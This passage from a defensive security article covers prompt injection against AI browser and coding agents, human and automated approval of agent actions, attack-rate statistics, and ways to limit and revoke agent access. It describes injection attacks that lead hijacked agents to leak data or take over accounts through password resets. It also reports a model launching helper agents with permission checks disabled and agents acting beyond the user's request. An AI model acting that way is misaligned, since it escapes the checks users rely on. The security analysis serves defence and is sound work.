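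A model can also start other agents with fewer checks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports cases in which the model launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. The model used these and similar workarounds to try to finish the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. A hijacked agent might launch helpers the same way to carry out an attacker's instructions.

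### How often do people approve harmful requests?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure does not prove that people are careless. To measure carelessness, researchers have to test people with requests they should refuse.

For Anthropic's experiment, a research company recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

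Anthropic published these results to support its decision to let software approve most actions. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, and people may be more careful with their own work. But low stakes alone would not explain why the testers did worse as they saw more prompts.

Better approval prompts seem to help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's requests, half of them harmful. In one example, a user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. A prompt that names the file and the auditor is accurate, but it looks harmless because the agent copied the full data in an earlier step.

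With a conventional prompt, volunteers approved 55% of the harmful requests. Giving the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. Volunteers still approved 24.2% with the best version, which also stated the combined effect, for instance that the attachment was built from raw invoice data. Only 20 people used each version, so the last improvement could be due to chance.

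These volunteers knew their job was to review requests, and half of the requests they saw were harmful. Real users rarely see attacks, so they probably miss a larger share of them. This may partly explain why Anthropic's testers, who saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones, did so much worse.

People also approve things they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of these extra actions. Of these participants, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Some of the extra actions were arguably helpful, so 40.3%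 is not a rate of security failures.

Another group in Yan's study first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 66.8% of the extra actions that the agent asked about. Their few "never" rules blocked 31 extra actions without anyone reading a prompt. If a user can do without a risky type of action for a while, banning it is safer than being asked about it.

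Users are also bad at noticing that an attacker has taken over an agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary tasks, such as answering mail or choosing a job candidate, and secretly compromised the agents helping them. When the only protection was a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual. An alert that interrupted their work raised this to 25%. Technical experts did no better than other participants. Li and colleagues suggest that experts focused on the quality of the work and trusted how the agent had produced it.

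*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence that a user trusts an agent. A vendor that responds to those approvals by asking for permission less often could be removing a safeguard the user still wants.

### Can software do the approving?

Some vendors offer a middle setting, such as "Automatically approve" in the Claude extension, in which software handles most approvals. Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its other apps.

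Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a separate model checks potentially risky actions against what the user asked for. This model does not receive the files and web pages the agent has read, so hostile text in them cannot influence it directly. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

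The table compares the three settings. The figures for dangerous commands come from Anthropic's experiment, and the injection figures come from a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which made 720 attempts against each model.

| Setting | Clearly dangerous commands stopped | Injections that succeeded against recent Claude models | Injections that succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
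|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves everything | 13.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Software screens each action | 89% | 0% | 5.83% |
| No checks | None | 0.09% on average | 19.03% |

Software was far better than people at recognising a clearly dangerous command, and it did not get worse during long sessions. In the injection test, the Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without checks, so screening could stop few more. Screening made a larger difference for OpenAI's model. Trajectory Labs connected all the models to the browser in the same way and left out the safeguards in the vendors' own browser extensions, so the results do not measure how often attacks succeed against Claude in Chrome.

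Screening works less well when an action is wrong only because of something the user did not say. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three programming agents on 128 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files, often without saying whose files to delete. Claude Code's automated checker approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the intended limits, Qwen Code's approved 80%, and OpenAI Codex's approved 93%. The checkers also blocked 10% to 37% of the actions within the limits. The samples were small, with only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code.

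Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete. With this addition, the checkers missed only 8% to 26% of the same out-of-scope actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Stating what the agent may touch is therefore an easy precaution in any mode, though these results concern agents that misjudge a request, not agents under attack.

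Anthropic found a similar weakness in an early version of its checker, which missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What does an attack rate of 0.08% mean?

Attack success rates vary with the model and the test, so a low rate reported by the vendor may not mean that a user can safely leave autonomous mode on. Anthropic reports a rate of less than 0.08% for its browser extension with Claude Opus 4.8. For the newer Opus 5, The Decoder, a technology news site, reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test of Opus 5 by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time.

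*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's score for defense against attacks hidden in outside content, which implies that nearly 3% of the attacks succeeded. The companies used different tests, so their scores do not show which product is safer.

Even for one model, the success rate of attacks depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attackers who had 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time despite safeguards.

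A low attack success rate applies only to the kinds of attack tested. Trajectory Labs recorded no successes in 720 attempts against each Claude model with screening on, but those attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that users will face, one could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 4%. Counting all 720 attempts would lower that limit to about 0.4%, but repeating a scenario adds little information.

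Neither limit covers a technique that was missing from the test. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that the researcher Johann Rehberger later designed an attack on Claude Code that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. *FrontierBreach*, a set of attacks from the AI security company PromptArmor, has succeeded against leading models from every provider it covers.

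The rate also doesn't measure bugs outside the model. In AgentForger, the attacker's instructions reached the builder as the employee's own request, so a model that was very good at ignoring hostile web pages might still have followed them.

Small success rates also add up when an attacker keeps trying. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.08% per attempt would give an attacker a 0.8% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, 7.7% in 100 and about 55% in 1,000.

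The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from Gray Swan that show how far real attempts are from independent:

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

With 100 attempts, attackers did much worse than independence would predict, probably because some targets resisted everything they tried.

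An average can also hide large differences between attacks. If one of 1,250 techniques always works and the rest never do, the average success rate is 0.08%. An attacker who sends 1,000 emails using one of the useless techniques achieves nothing, but anyone who finds the one that works can use it against every customer. An attacker who learns from each failure might find it sooner than one who guesses at random. The 55% figure is therefore a reason not to dismiss a small rate, but it is not a forecast.

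### What is the switch worth?

Turning off autonomous mode helps most when an attack makes the agent start a task that the user did not request. The forged click in the Claude extension made an approval box appear when the user had asked for nothing, which is easier to notice than one bad step in a task the user wanted. Manifold rated the flaw less severe with approvals on. An instruction hidden in an email is harder to catch because the harmful request appears among legitimate ones, and the studies suggest that many users would approve it. Turning off autonomous mode would not have helped against AgentForger.

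The benefit also depends on which mode the user is leaving. Someone who runs an agent with no checks would probably be safer with either automatic screening or manual approval. But a user who switches from automatic screening to manual approval could lose protection if she then approves everything without reading it. The exception is a forged request, which the screening software would treat as hers but which she would know she had not made. A vendor that advises customers to turn off autonomous mode should therefore tell them which setting to use instead and what kind of prompt to refuse.

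For light use, approving actions takes little time. In Yan's study, participants who had to allow or deny all 18 actions spent an average of less than two and a half minutes doing so. Automatic screening reduced the prompts to 10 but saved only 22 seconds. But a programmer might see 100 prompts in a long session. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, a conventional prompt typically took 16 seconds. At that rate, 100 prompts would take 27 minutes, or 55 minutes with the most informative prompts, which took 33 seconds each.

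She also could not leave the agent to work overnight, which is one of the main reasons to use autonomous mode. Anthropic says business customers who adopted automatic screening complete about 25% more code changes, though the heaviest users may have been the most likely to adopt it.

People who tire of permission prompts often turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files involved actions the user had set the agent to approve automatically. Manual approval is therefore best for short, occasional tasks while a vendor spends days or weeks fixing a specific bug. If the job is long or no fix is expected soon, it is safer to postpone the work or limit what the agent can access.

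## How far does limiting the agent's accounts reduce the harm?

Limiting the accounts an agent can reach doesn't fix the flaw, but it reduces what an attacker gains from it. A stranger's email may still hijack the agent, but the agent can only misuse the accounts it can reach. This protection doesn't depend on the user reading a prompt carefully, and it limits the damage from flaws that nobody has reported yet. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) advises companies to assume that someone will hijack the agent, work out the worst it could do, and remove any access it doesn't need. Borah works for Akto, which sells security for agents, but following the advice doesn't require buying anything.

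| Method | What it blocks | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate browser profile with no sensitive sign-ins | Use of accounts open in the user's main profile | Accounts she signs in to in the new profile, and programs on the same computer |
| Dedicated account for the agent | Access to anything nobody has shared with that account | Everything shared with it |
| Disconnected connector | New requests through that connector | Browser sessions, other connectors and saved copies |
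| Read-only permission | Sending, editing and deleting through that connector | Private data, which may leave by another route |
| One project or repository | Access to the others | Everything in the chosen one |
| Site allowlist | Visits to other sites | Attacks and leaks through permitted sites |
| Revoked token | Renewal of the connector's access | Browser sessions and, for a while, tokens already issued |

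### Separate profiles and accounts

OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes an agent that works inside the user's own Chrome profile, with all its sign-ins. The agent runs only in the profile where the extension is installed, so the user can install it in a new, empty profile. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer and does not use the saved passwords, open tabs or sign-ins from the user's own browser, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that this browser also keeps its own sign-ins.

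These browsers start empty but keep the logins that users add. If a user signs in to her energy supplier in the cloud browser to compare tariffs, she stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or she clears that site's data. The model never sees her password, but a hijacked agent could use her account without it while the session is open.

Trail of Bits recommends isolating the agent from the user's sessions as a short-term measure. Isolation also stops a malicious page from using the agent to sign the user's browser in to an account the attacker controls, where the user might enter private information. Trail of Bits acknowledges that isolation removes much of the convenience people want from these products. A separate browser profile on the user's computer isolates only browser data, so it would not necessarily have stopped Zenity's attacks on programs running on that computer.

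A company can give the agent a dedicated account and share only what the agent needs with that account, such as one calendar and one folder. A Google connection in ChatGPT can reach only content that the connected account can access, according to OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*.

A dedicated account also separates the agent's activity from its user's. When an agent works in a person's session, the website cannot distinguish the agent's clicks from that person's, as the security company Token explains in *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (The Hacker News, 2026). If the agent has its own account, its actions appear under its own name, and an administrator can disable that account without locking an employee out of her work.

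### Connectors that users cannot narrow

Some connectors offer little control over what an agent can access. Asana has replaced its beta connector with a generally available version, but the new one has no separate permissions for reading, editing or particular projects. Users who authorise it give the agent all their own rights in Asana through every available tool, including tools that Asana adds later. A developer can restrict a connection to chosen workspaces, but to narrow it further a customer would need a dedicated Asana account that belongs to fewer projects. Asana does limit the damage from a stolen token by making it work only with the connector, not with Asana's wider API.

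According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, users also have to approve every permission requested for the Google apps they connect, but they can choose which apps to connect, for example Calendar without Gmail.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a setting called "Allow read actions", which lets ChatGPT read without asking but requires it to ask before changing anything. This setting only controls approval, so the connector can still send or delete if the user approves a harmful request. To make the connector read-only, someone has to withhold its ability to write. In a managed workspace, administrators may be able to do this by limiting the permissions the app can request from Google or by disabling particular actions in ChatGPT.

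Even a read-only connector can supply the data for a theft. An agent that can read documents and send mail can copy a contract into a message, even if it cannot edit the documents. OpenAI warns administrators about this risk in *Lockdown Mode*, which describes an optional setting that blocks many of the routes by which data can leave ChatGPT. The setting turns off agent mode and limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so it is closer to switching the agent off than to narrowing its scope. It does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

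Limiting an account to one agent does not always keep it out of others. eWeek's *Google Dialogflow CX Flaw Shows AI Chatbots Need Stronger Access Controls* (2026) reports that the security firm Varonis found a flaw in a Google service for building chatbots. Someone with permission to edit one agent could reach others in the same cloud project, because the agents could share the environment that ran their code. Google resolved the flaw in June 2026, about seven months after Varonis reported it, and Varonis found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Until then, administrators who relied on permissions for each agent had weaker separation than the settings suggested. Putting sensitive agents in separate projects would have been safer.

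### Site allowlists

Anthropic and OpenAI use "allowlist" differently. In Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*, an organisation's allowlist lists the sites Claude is permitted to use. In OpenAI's Chrome extension, it lists the sites the agent may use without asking again, and the agent can still ask to use others. Adding a site to OpenAI's list therefore loosens the controls. To forbid a site, the user has to put it on the blocklist.

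Anthropic's site list also covers the browser built into its desktop app, but it controls only which web addresses Claude can open and act on. A connector does not need to open a web page, so blocking the mail site would probably leave a mail connector working. Disabling the Chrome extension for an organisation does not disable the built-in browser, which has its own setting that is on by default on Enterprise plans.

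A list of allowed sites limits an agent more reliably when software enforces it than when it is only part of a plan the user approved. Borah reports a test in which the agent visited a site that was not in the approved plan. Other browsers also restrict where their agents can operate. According to Token, administrators can enable Microsoft Edge's agent site by site, and Google limits Chrome's agent to the sites a task requires.

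### Which accounts lead to others?

Counting the accounts an agent is signed in to can understate what an attacker could reach, because one account often opens another. Suppose the agent's profile is signed in to mail, documents, calendar, chat and a code host, a service that stores source code. Each has its own password. The chat service and the code host send password-reset codes to the mail account, and a code is enough to set a new password. The links are:

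- **Mail** leads to chat and the code host, so an attacker who starts there can reach three accounts, including mail itself.
- **Documents** leads nowhere else, so the attacker can reach one.
- **Calendar** leads nowhere else, so the attacker can reach one.
- **Chat** leads nowhere else, so the attacker can reach one.
- **The code host** leads nowhere else, so the attacker can reach one.

An attacker can get into an account through a session that is already open or by resetting the password. A reset is worse because the attacker can then sign in from another computer, lock the user out and keep access after she turns the agent off. An open session usually gives less control, since many services ask for the password again before changing security settings. The table includes both kinds of access. Its last column assumes that chat and the code host also require a second factor the agent cannot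 read, both to sign in and to reset a password.

| Accounts the profile is signed in to | Accounts the attacker can enter | Accounts the attacker can take over by reset | Accounts the attacker can enter if a second factor protects chat and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| All except documents | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| All except mail | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All except chat | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Mail, documents and calendar | 5 | 2 | 3 |
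| Mail only | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Documents and calendar | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Removing either documents or mail leaves four accounts within the attacker's reach. Removing mail is usually the better first step, because without it the attacker can no longer take over chat or the code host, and signing the agent out of those two would then work too. But this count gives every account equal weight, and a company whose documents include medical records might sensibly remove documents first.

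Signing the agent out of chat but not email achieves little, because an attacker can request a password reset for the chat account, have the agent read the code in the inbox, and get back in. Zenity's account takeovers through Claude in Chrome relied on such resets. The reset email might alert the user, but the agent could delete it before she saw it.

Many people don't know how their accounts are linked. Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022), in *I’m Surprised So Much Is Connected*, mapped the accounts, devices and passwords of 20 people and found that they underestimated how important their critical accounts were. The study models one attacker who steals a device with an open mail session and uses it to reset passwords. An attacker who hijacks an agent in a signed-in browser has much the same opportunity without stealing a device.

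Email is the most common link between accounts. *A Longitudinal Study on Web-sites Password Management (in)Security* (2019) cites an examination of 239 websites, most of which used email for account recovery. Single sign-on also links accounts, because an open session in one can let the agent into every service that accepts that login. Many companies use one sign-in for mail, documents and calendar, so an employee could not sign out of documents alone and would need a site block or a dedicated account.

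Attackers have already used an AI tool to reach a user's other accounts. The cloud-hosting company Vercel (2026) reports that an attacker compromised Context.ai, an AI tool used by a Vercel employee, and used that access to take over the employee's Google Workspace account. The attacker then gained further access from that account.

### What does a second factor change?

A second authentication factor helps only if the attacker has no other route into the account that avoids it. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings on the Security* (2024) scores accounts on this principle. A route that requires several factors gets the score of the strongest one, because the attacker needs them all. The account as a whole gets the score of its weakest route.

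For example, suppose a mailbox the agent can read scores 1, a password scores 2, and an authenticator app on the user's phone scores 3. Chat requires both the password and the app at sign-in, but only an emailed code for account recovery. Chat's score is therefore min(max(2, 3), 1) = 1, and the app adds no protection against a hijacked agent. If recovery also required the app, the score would be min(max(2, 3), max(1, 3)) = 3.

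With that change, the attacker cannot take over chat or the code host in any row of the table. Signing out of chat now removes it from the attacker's reach. The second factor does not close sessions that are already open, so a profile still signed in to all five accounts exposes all five. The second factor also has to arrive somewhere the agent cannot read it, which rules out codes sent by email and text messages that the user reads in a browser tab.

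Mail providers could also protect the reset messages. *A Longitudinal Study on Web-sites Password Management (in)Security* describes a proposal to tag recovery emails and show them only after the user passes a two-factor check. A dishonest mail provider could get around this, according to the study, but that matters less here because a hijacked agent sees only what the provider shows the user. With the check in place, the agent could still summarise ordinary mail but couldn't read reset codes.

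### Why disconnecting may not end access

Connectors and browsers stay signed in by different means. A connector typically holds a temporary access token and a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. A browser usually holds a session cookie, a small file that identifies it to a website as signed in. Disconnecting a mail connector does not delete that cookie. ChatGPT may use a connector, the cloud browser or both for a task, so it could still reach the mailbox through an open session in the cloud browser. Changing a connector's permissions does less than disconnecting it, because according to OpenAI the change neither disconnects the app nor revokes the access granted by the provider.

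Disabling an account also may not end an attacker's access immediately. In Microsoft's sign-in system, Entra ID, access tokens last an hour by default. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that if an administrator disables an account and revokes its refresh tokens, an access token that an attacker already holds keeps working until it expires. The service that receives the token checks only its signature and contents, not the account's current status in Entra ID.

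Some applications support continuous access evaluation, which lets Entra ID cancel access in near real time. Microsoft lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours because it relies on cancellation, rather than early expiry, to keep them safe. An administrator therefore needs to know whether an application supports continuous access evaluation as well as how long its tokens last.

Browser sessions can last even longer. Signing in to a web application through Entra ID creates two sessions, one with Entra ID and one with the application. Microsoft says that Entra ID cannot directly revoke the application's session, and that the application might never check back with Entra ID while that session is valid.

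A user who wants to cut off an agent completely, perhaps because she suspects an attack, should work in this order:

1. **Stop the agent.** Cancel its scheduled tasks and any that start automatically, then turn off the extension or product. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes tasks that run whenever new mail arrives, so an attacker's next email could otherwise start the agent again.
2. **Secure the mail account** from a browser the agent cannot use. Change the password, check the recovery address and forwarding rules, and sign out all other sessions. If mail comes later, the attacker can use it to re-enter accounts that the user has just secured.
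3. **Secure the accounts that mail can reset**, which in the example are chat and the code host.
4. **Remove the agent's access at each provider**, then disconnect the accounts in the agent's settings.
5. **Clear the agent's own browser data**, including any cloud browser.
6. **Check the activity logs** until the last access token has expired.

If there is no sign of an attack, she can skip the password changes. If the attacker may have entered her account with the agent's vendor, she should end the active sessions on that account too. ChatGPT has a page for this, but OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* says the page is not available for accounts that use an organisation's single sign-on, so those users would need their administrator's help.

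For a company account, Microsoft recommends disabling the user, then revoking refresh tokens, then disabling the user's devices. A vendor can do part of this for all its customers at once, as Asana did when it reset their connections.

### What limited access still leaves exposed

A useful agent needs some access, often to the riskiest account. An agent that summarises mail has to read it, and in the example, access to the mail also gives access to two other accounts through password resets. One compromise is to give the agent a separate mailbox and forward only the messages it needs. Password resets would then go to an inbox the agent cannot open, although a hijacked agent could still leak the forwarded messages.

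Disconnecting an account does not erase what the agent has already read. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, disconnecting an app does not automatically delete chats, saved files or memories. ChatGPT may also share relevant memories with other connected apps, so a detail from a disconnected mailbox could later reach another service unless the user also deletes the memory and the chats that contain it. If an administrator has set up a shared index of company files, it can keep updating for other staff after one employee disconnects. Anthropic saves side-panel sessions to the user's history, and the user can reopen them on other devices.

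In Zenity's research, the false entries an attacker adds to the browser history never expire. They could mislead the agent again after the user reconnects her accounts, unless she also clears the history.

An attacker can also use a permitted site both to deliver the attack and to receive the stolen data. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram user. When she asked the agent for a summary, it followed the instructions in the message and collected contact names or parts of other messages. Where the agent could write in Instagram's chat, it could send this data to the attacker there. Neither an allowlist containing only Instagram nor a separate profile signed in only to Instagram would have stopped this. On a site where strangers can write to the user, the agent should have either no access to private messages or no way to send anything.

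## How do organisations decide whether to keep, restrict or disable an agent?

A security team usually learns about a flaw in an agent from a news report or a researcher's blog. Managers then want to know whether to turn off a tool that staff use every day. Until the vendor has a patch, the team can keep the agent as it is, restrict it or disable it.

Two invented organisations show how the choice can differ. At a design studio, ten people use a browser agent to collect reference images and summarise client mail. At a hospital, 200 clerks use the same agent to sort referrals and book appointments. A researcher has published a working demonstration in which a stranger takes over the agent by sending an email, and the vendor has given no date for a fix.

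### What the team needs to know

| Question | Where to look | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting the flaw? | Vendor notices, government alerts, the organisation's own logs | Real attacks justify stronger measures and a search for damage already done |
| Who uses the agent? | The administrator's console, lists of installed browser extensions | The studio can speak to ten people, but the hospital needs a central setting |
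| What can the agent reach? | Its signed-in accounts and connectors, and any accounts its mailbox can reset | Sets the size of the worst loss |
| Does the mitigation block the known attack? | A test by the researcher or by the organisation | An untested mitigation may not work |
| When is a fix due? | A written answer from the vendor | People tolerate a disruptive measure more easily for a week than for a year |
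| Can an administrator switch the agent off for everyone? | The admin settings, tried on one computer | Without a central switch, the measure depends on each employee |

Teams cannot answer these questions from a published severity score alone. Manifold scored the forged click in the Claude extension 7.7 or 9.6 depending on the approval mode, so a team has to know which mode its staff use. Teams also need to test the central switch, because one product can contain several agents. For example, disabling Anthropic's Chrome extension leaves the browser in Anthropic's desktop app running.

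### SSVC: how urgent is the flaw?

Carnegie Mellon University and CISA developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree that turns facts about a flaw into a level of urgency. CISA (2022) publishes a version for government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, which any other organisation may also use. It has four outcomes:

- Track: take no action now, and fix the flaw in the normal update cycle.
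- Track\*: keep to the normal cycle, but watch the flaw more closely.
- Attend: involve supervisors, and fix the flaw sooner than normal.
- Act: involve the organisation's leaders, and fix the flaw as soon as possible.

The team decides by answering four questions. It cannot answer "unknown", so where evidence is missing it must choose the most reasonable assumption.

**Exploitation.** The possible answers are "none", "public proof of concept" and "active". The researcher has published a demonstration and nobody has reported an attack, so the answer for both organisations is "public proof of concept". CISA also gives this answer when the attack method is well known, which would cover many prompt injections even if nobody had published the text. It recommends recording the date of the answer, since attacks can start at any time.

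**Automatable** is "yes" if an attacker can reliably automate finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and triggering the flaw. An effective barrier to any one of these steps makes it "no". Here an attacker can send the same email to thousands of addresses without knowing who uses the agent. The user still has to ask the agent to read her mail, but people do that every day. Wu and colleagues needed only about two attempts on average to hijack an email agent, so "yes" is the safer answer. The forged click would more likely get a "no", because the attacker first needs an extension on the victim's computer.

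**Technical impact** is rated "partial" or "total", depending on how much control the attacker gains over the vulnerable component. The email can make the agent do anything it is able to do, so its impact is "total". The forged click could only start nine fixed tasks, so its impact is closer to "partial". The rating covers control of the agent, not the whole organisation, so an agent signed in to one empty account gets the same rating as one signed in to patient records.

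The **mission and well-being** answer combines how much the organisation's essential work depends on the component with how much a compromise could harm people. The studio's answer is "low" because it can work without the agent and a leak would probably not injure anyone or bankrupt several people. The hospital's clerks use the agent for a function that the hospital cannot stop, which CISA rates as "high" however small the harm to the public.

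The tree then gives these results:

| Situation | Studio | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Public demonstration, attack can be automated | Track | Attend |
| Public demonstration, attack cannot be automated | Track | Attend |
| Active attacks, attack can be automated | Attend | Act |
| Active attacks, attack cannot be automated | Track | Act |

The question about automation is the hardest of the four to answer, but it affects only the studio's outcome, and only once attacks begin. The hospital's outcome depends more on how its clerks use the agent. If they used it only to summarise mail, and a mistake could injure a patient but not kill several, the answer to the last question would be "medium" and the outcome would drop from Attend to Track\*.

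SSVC rates how urgently a team should respond to a flaw, but it doesn't specify which measure to take. CISA wrote the SSVC outcomes mainly for flaws with patches, and each outcome sets how quickly to remediate. CISA also advises teams to record whether a workaround exists and how disruptive it is, but this does not change the outcome. A team with no patch therefore has to decide what each level means. For Track, it might restrict the agent at the next routine change. For Attend, it might do so within days. For Act, it might disable the agent the same day unless a tested restriction blocks the attack. On that scale, the studio can wait until its next routine change, while the hospital should restrict its agent this week.

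The hospital's dependence on the agent makes the flaw more urgent to address, but it also makes switching the agent off more disruptive. This is a reason to look for a less drastic measure.

### CISA's rule for exploited flaws

US federal civilian agencies also face binding deadlines. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive issued on 10 June, builds on a 2021 order that created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers have used. Agencies must start following the new deadlines by 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for the US government.

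The directive asks whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and whether the attacker gains partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations. The deadlines run from three days to the next scheduled major upgrade. For the email flaw, which an attacker can automate and which gives total control of the agent, they are:

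| | Publicly exposed | Not publicly exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the catalogue | 3 days | 60 days |
| In the catalogue | 3 days, plus a check for signs of compromise | 3 days, plus a check for signs of compromise |

Until CISA lists the flaw, the deadline depends on whether a clerk's browser counts as publicly exposed. Under the directive, a system is exposed if untrusted parties can reach it over a public network. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* says agencies must track systems that outsiders can reach at a routable internet address, which suggests that CISA had servers in mind. A laptop behind the hospital's firewall would not normally qualify. But the agent on that laptop reads email from anyone who knows the address, so the hospital would be wise to treat the laptop as exposed.

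The hospital should not wait for CISA to list the flaw. CISA says it adds a flaw to its catalogue only if the flaw has a CVE, evidence of exploitation and clear guidance on mitigation. Vendors often assign no CVE to a prompt injection in a hosted agent, so such a flaw could stay out of the catalogue even while attackers were using it.

The directive also says little about flaws that have no patch, as *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out. The alert calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people may mistake them for a schedule every organisation should follow.

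The catalogue's individual entries do cover flaws with no available mitigation. NVD's *CVE-2026-55255* reproduces the current instruction for a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents. Agencies must apply the vendor's mitigations or "discontinue use of the product if mitigations are unavailable."

CISA listed that flaw on 7 July 2026, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Langflow security advisory (AV26-670)* (2026), and set agencies a deadline of 10 July (Knox Systems, *Knox CVE Database*). Langflow already had a corrected version, so agencies could update it and keep using it. They had to do similar work again within a month, because CISA added another Langflow flaw to the catalogue in August (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws*).

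The July flaw also shows how widely the two methods can differ. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-55255* lists CISA's SSVC answers as active exploitation, not automatable and total impact. With a mission rating of "low", those answers lead to Track. The directive allows three days if the system is publicly exposed, because its deadline does not depend on how much the organisation relies on the product. A small company that runs Langflow on the open internet should follow the three-day deadline, since attackers are already using the flaw and an update is available.

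### When a restriction is enough

CISA sometimes lets agencies keep using a product before a patch is available, provided they restrict it. In May 2026 it listed a flaw in PAN-OS, the software on Palo Alto Networks firewalls, about a week before the vendor expected to release fixes. Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reports that CISA told agencies to limit one sign-in portal to trusted parts of the network, or disable it if they did not need it. The blog called these extra instructions unusual. Agencies could keep their firewalls running while they waited for the fixes, as the hospital would like to do with its agent.

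A restriction can also change the deadline. For instance, taking a system off the internet can move it into a category with a longer deadline, according to Inside Privacy. FedRAMP does not require cloud providers to remove the cause of a flaw if they mitigate it enough that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the system from the internet. It also tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless evidence shows they cannot.

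The hospital could apply the same reasoning by stopping the agent from reading outside mail. A stranger's email would then no longer reach the model, and the deadline in the table would lengthen from three days to 60. However, the agent might still read outsiders' text in a shared document or calendar invitation, so the hospital would have to block those routes too before calling the agent unexposed.

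If attackers are already using the flaw, the team also has to find out whether they got in. CISA tells agencies to collect evidence before they patch and to avoid destroying it while they contain the problem, according to Inside Privacy's summary of its guidance. For an agent, that means stopping it first and then saving its task history, sent mail and record of shared files. Clearing the agent's browser data too early could erase the only record of what it did.

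### Is the agent worth the risk?

SSVC and the directive do not count the benefit of using the agent. A simple way to include it is to compare the expected net value of each option while the organisation waits for a fix:

> net value = value of use − (chance of a successful attack × loss if it succeeds)

All the figures below are invented. They are based on a four-week wait and an agent that saves each user two hours a week, valued at $50 an hour. The studio restricts the agent by moving it to a browser profile with no client files. The hospital cuts off the agent's access to outside mail and the booking system, so clerks book appointments by hand. In these simplified examples, restricting the agent reduces the loss from an attack but not its likelihood.

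| | Studio | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Value of unrestricted use | $4,000 | $80,000 |
| Value of restricted use | $2,400 | $32,000 |
| Chance of a successful attack | 0.5% | 5% |
| Loss without restriction | $200,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Loss with restriction | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Net value if it keeps the agent unchanged | $3,000 | −$170,000 |
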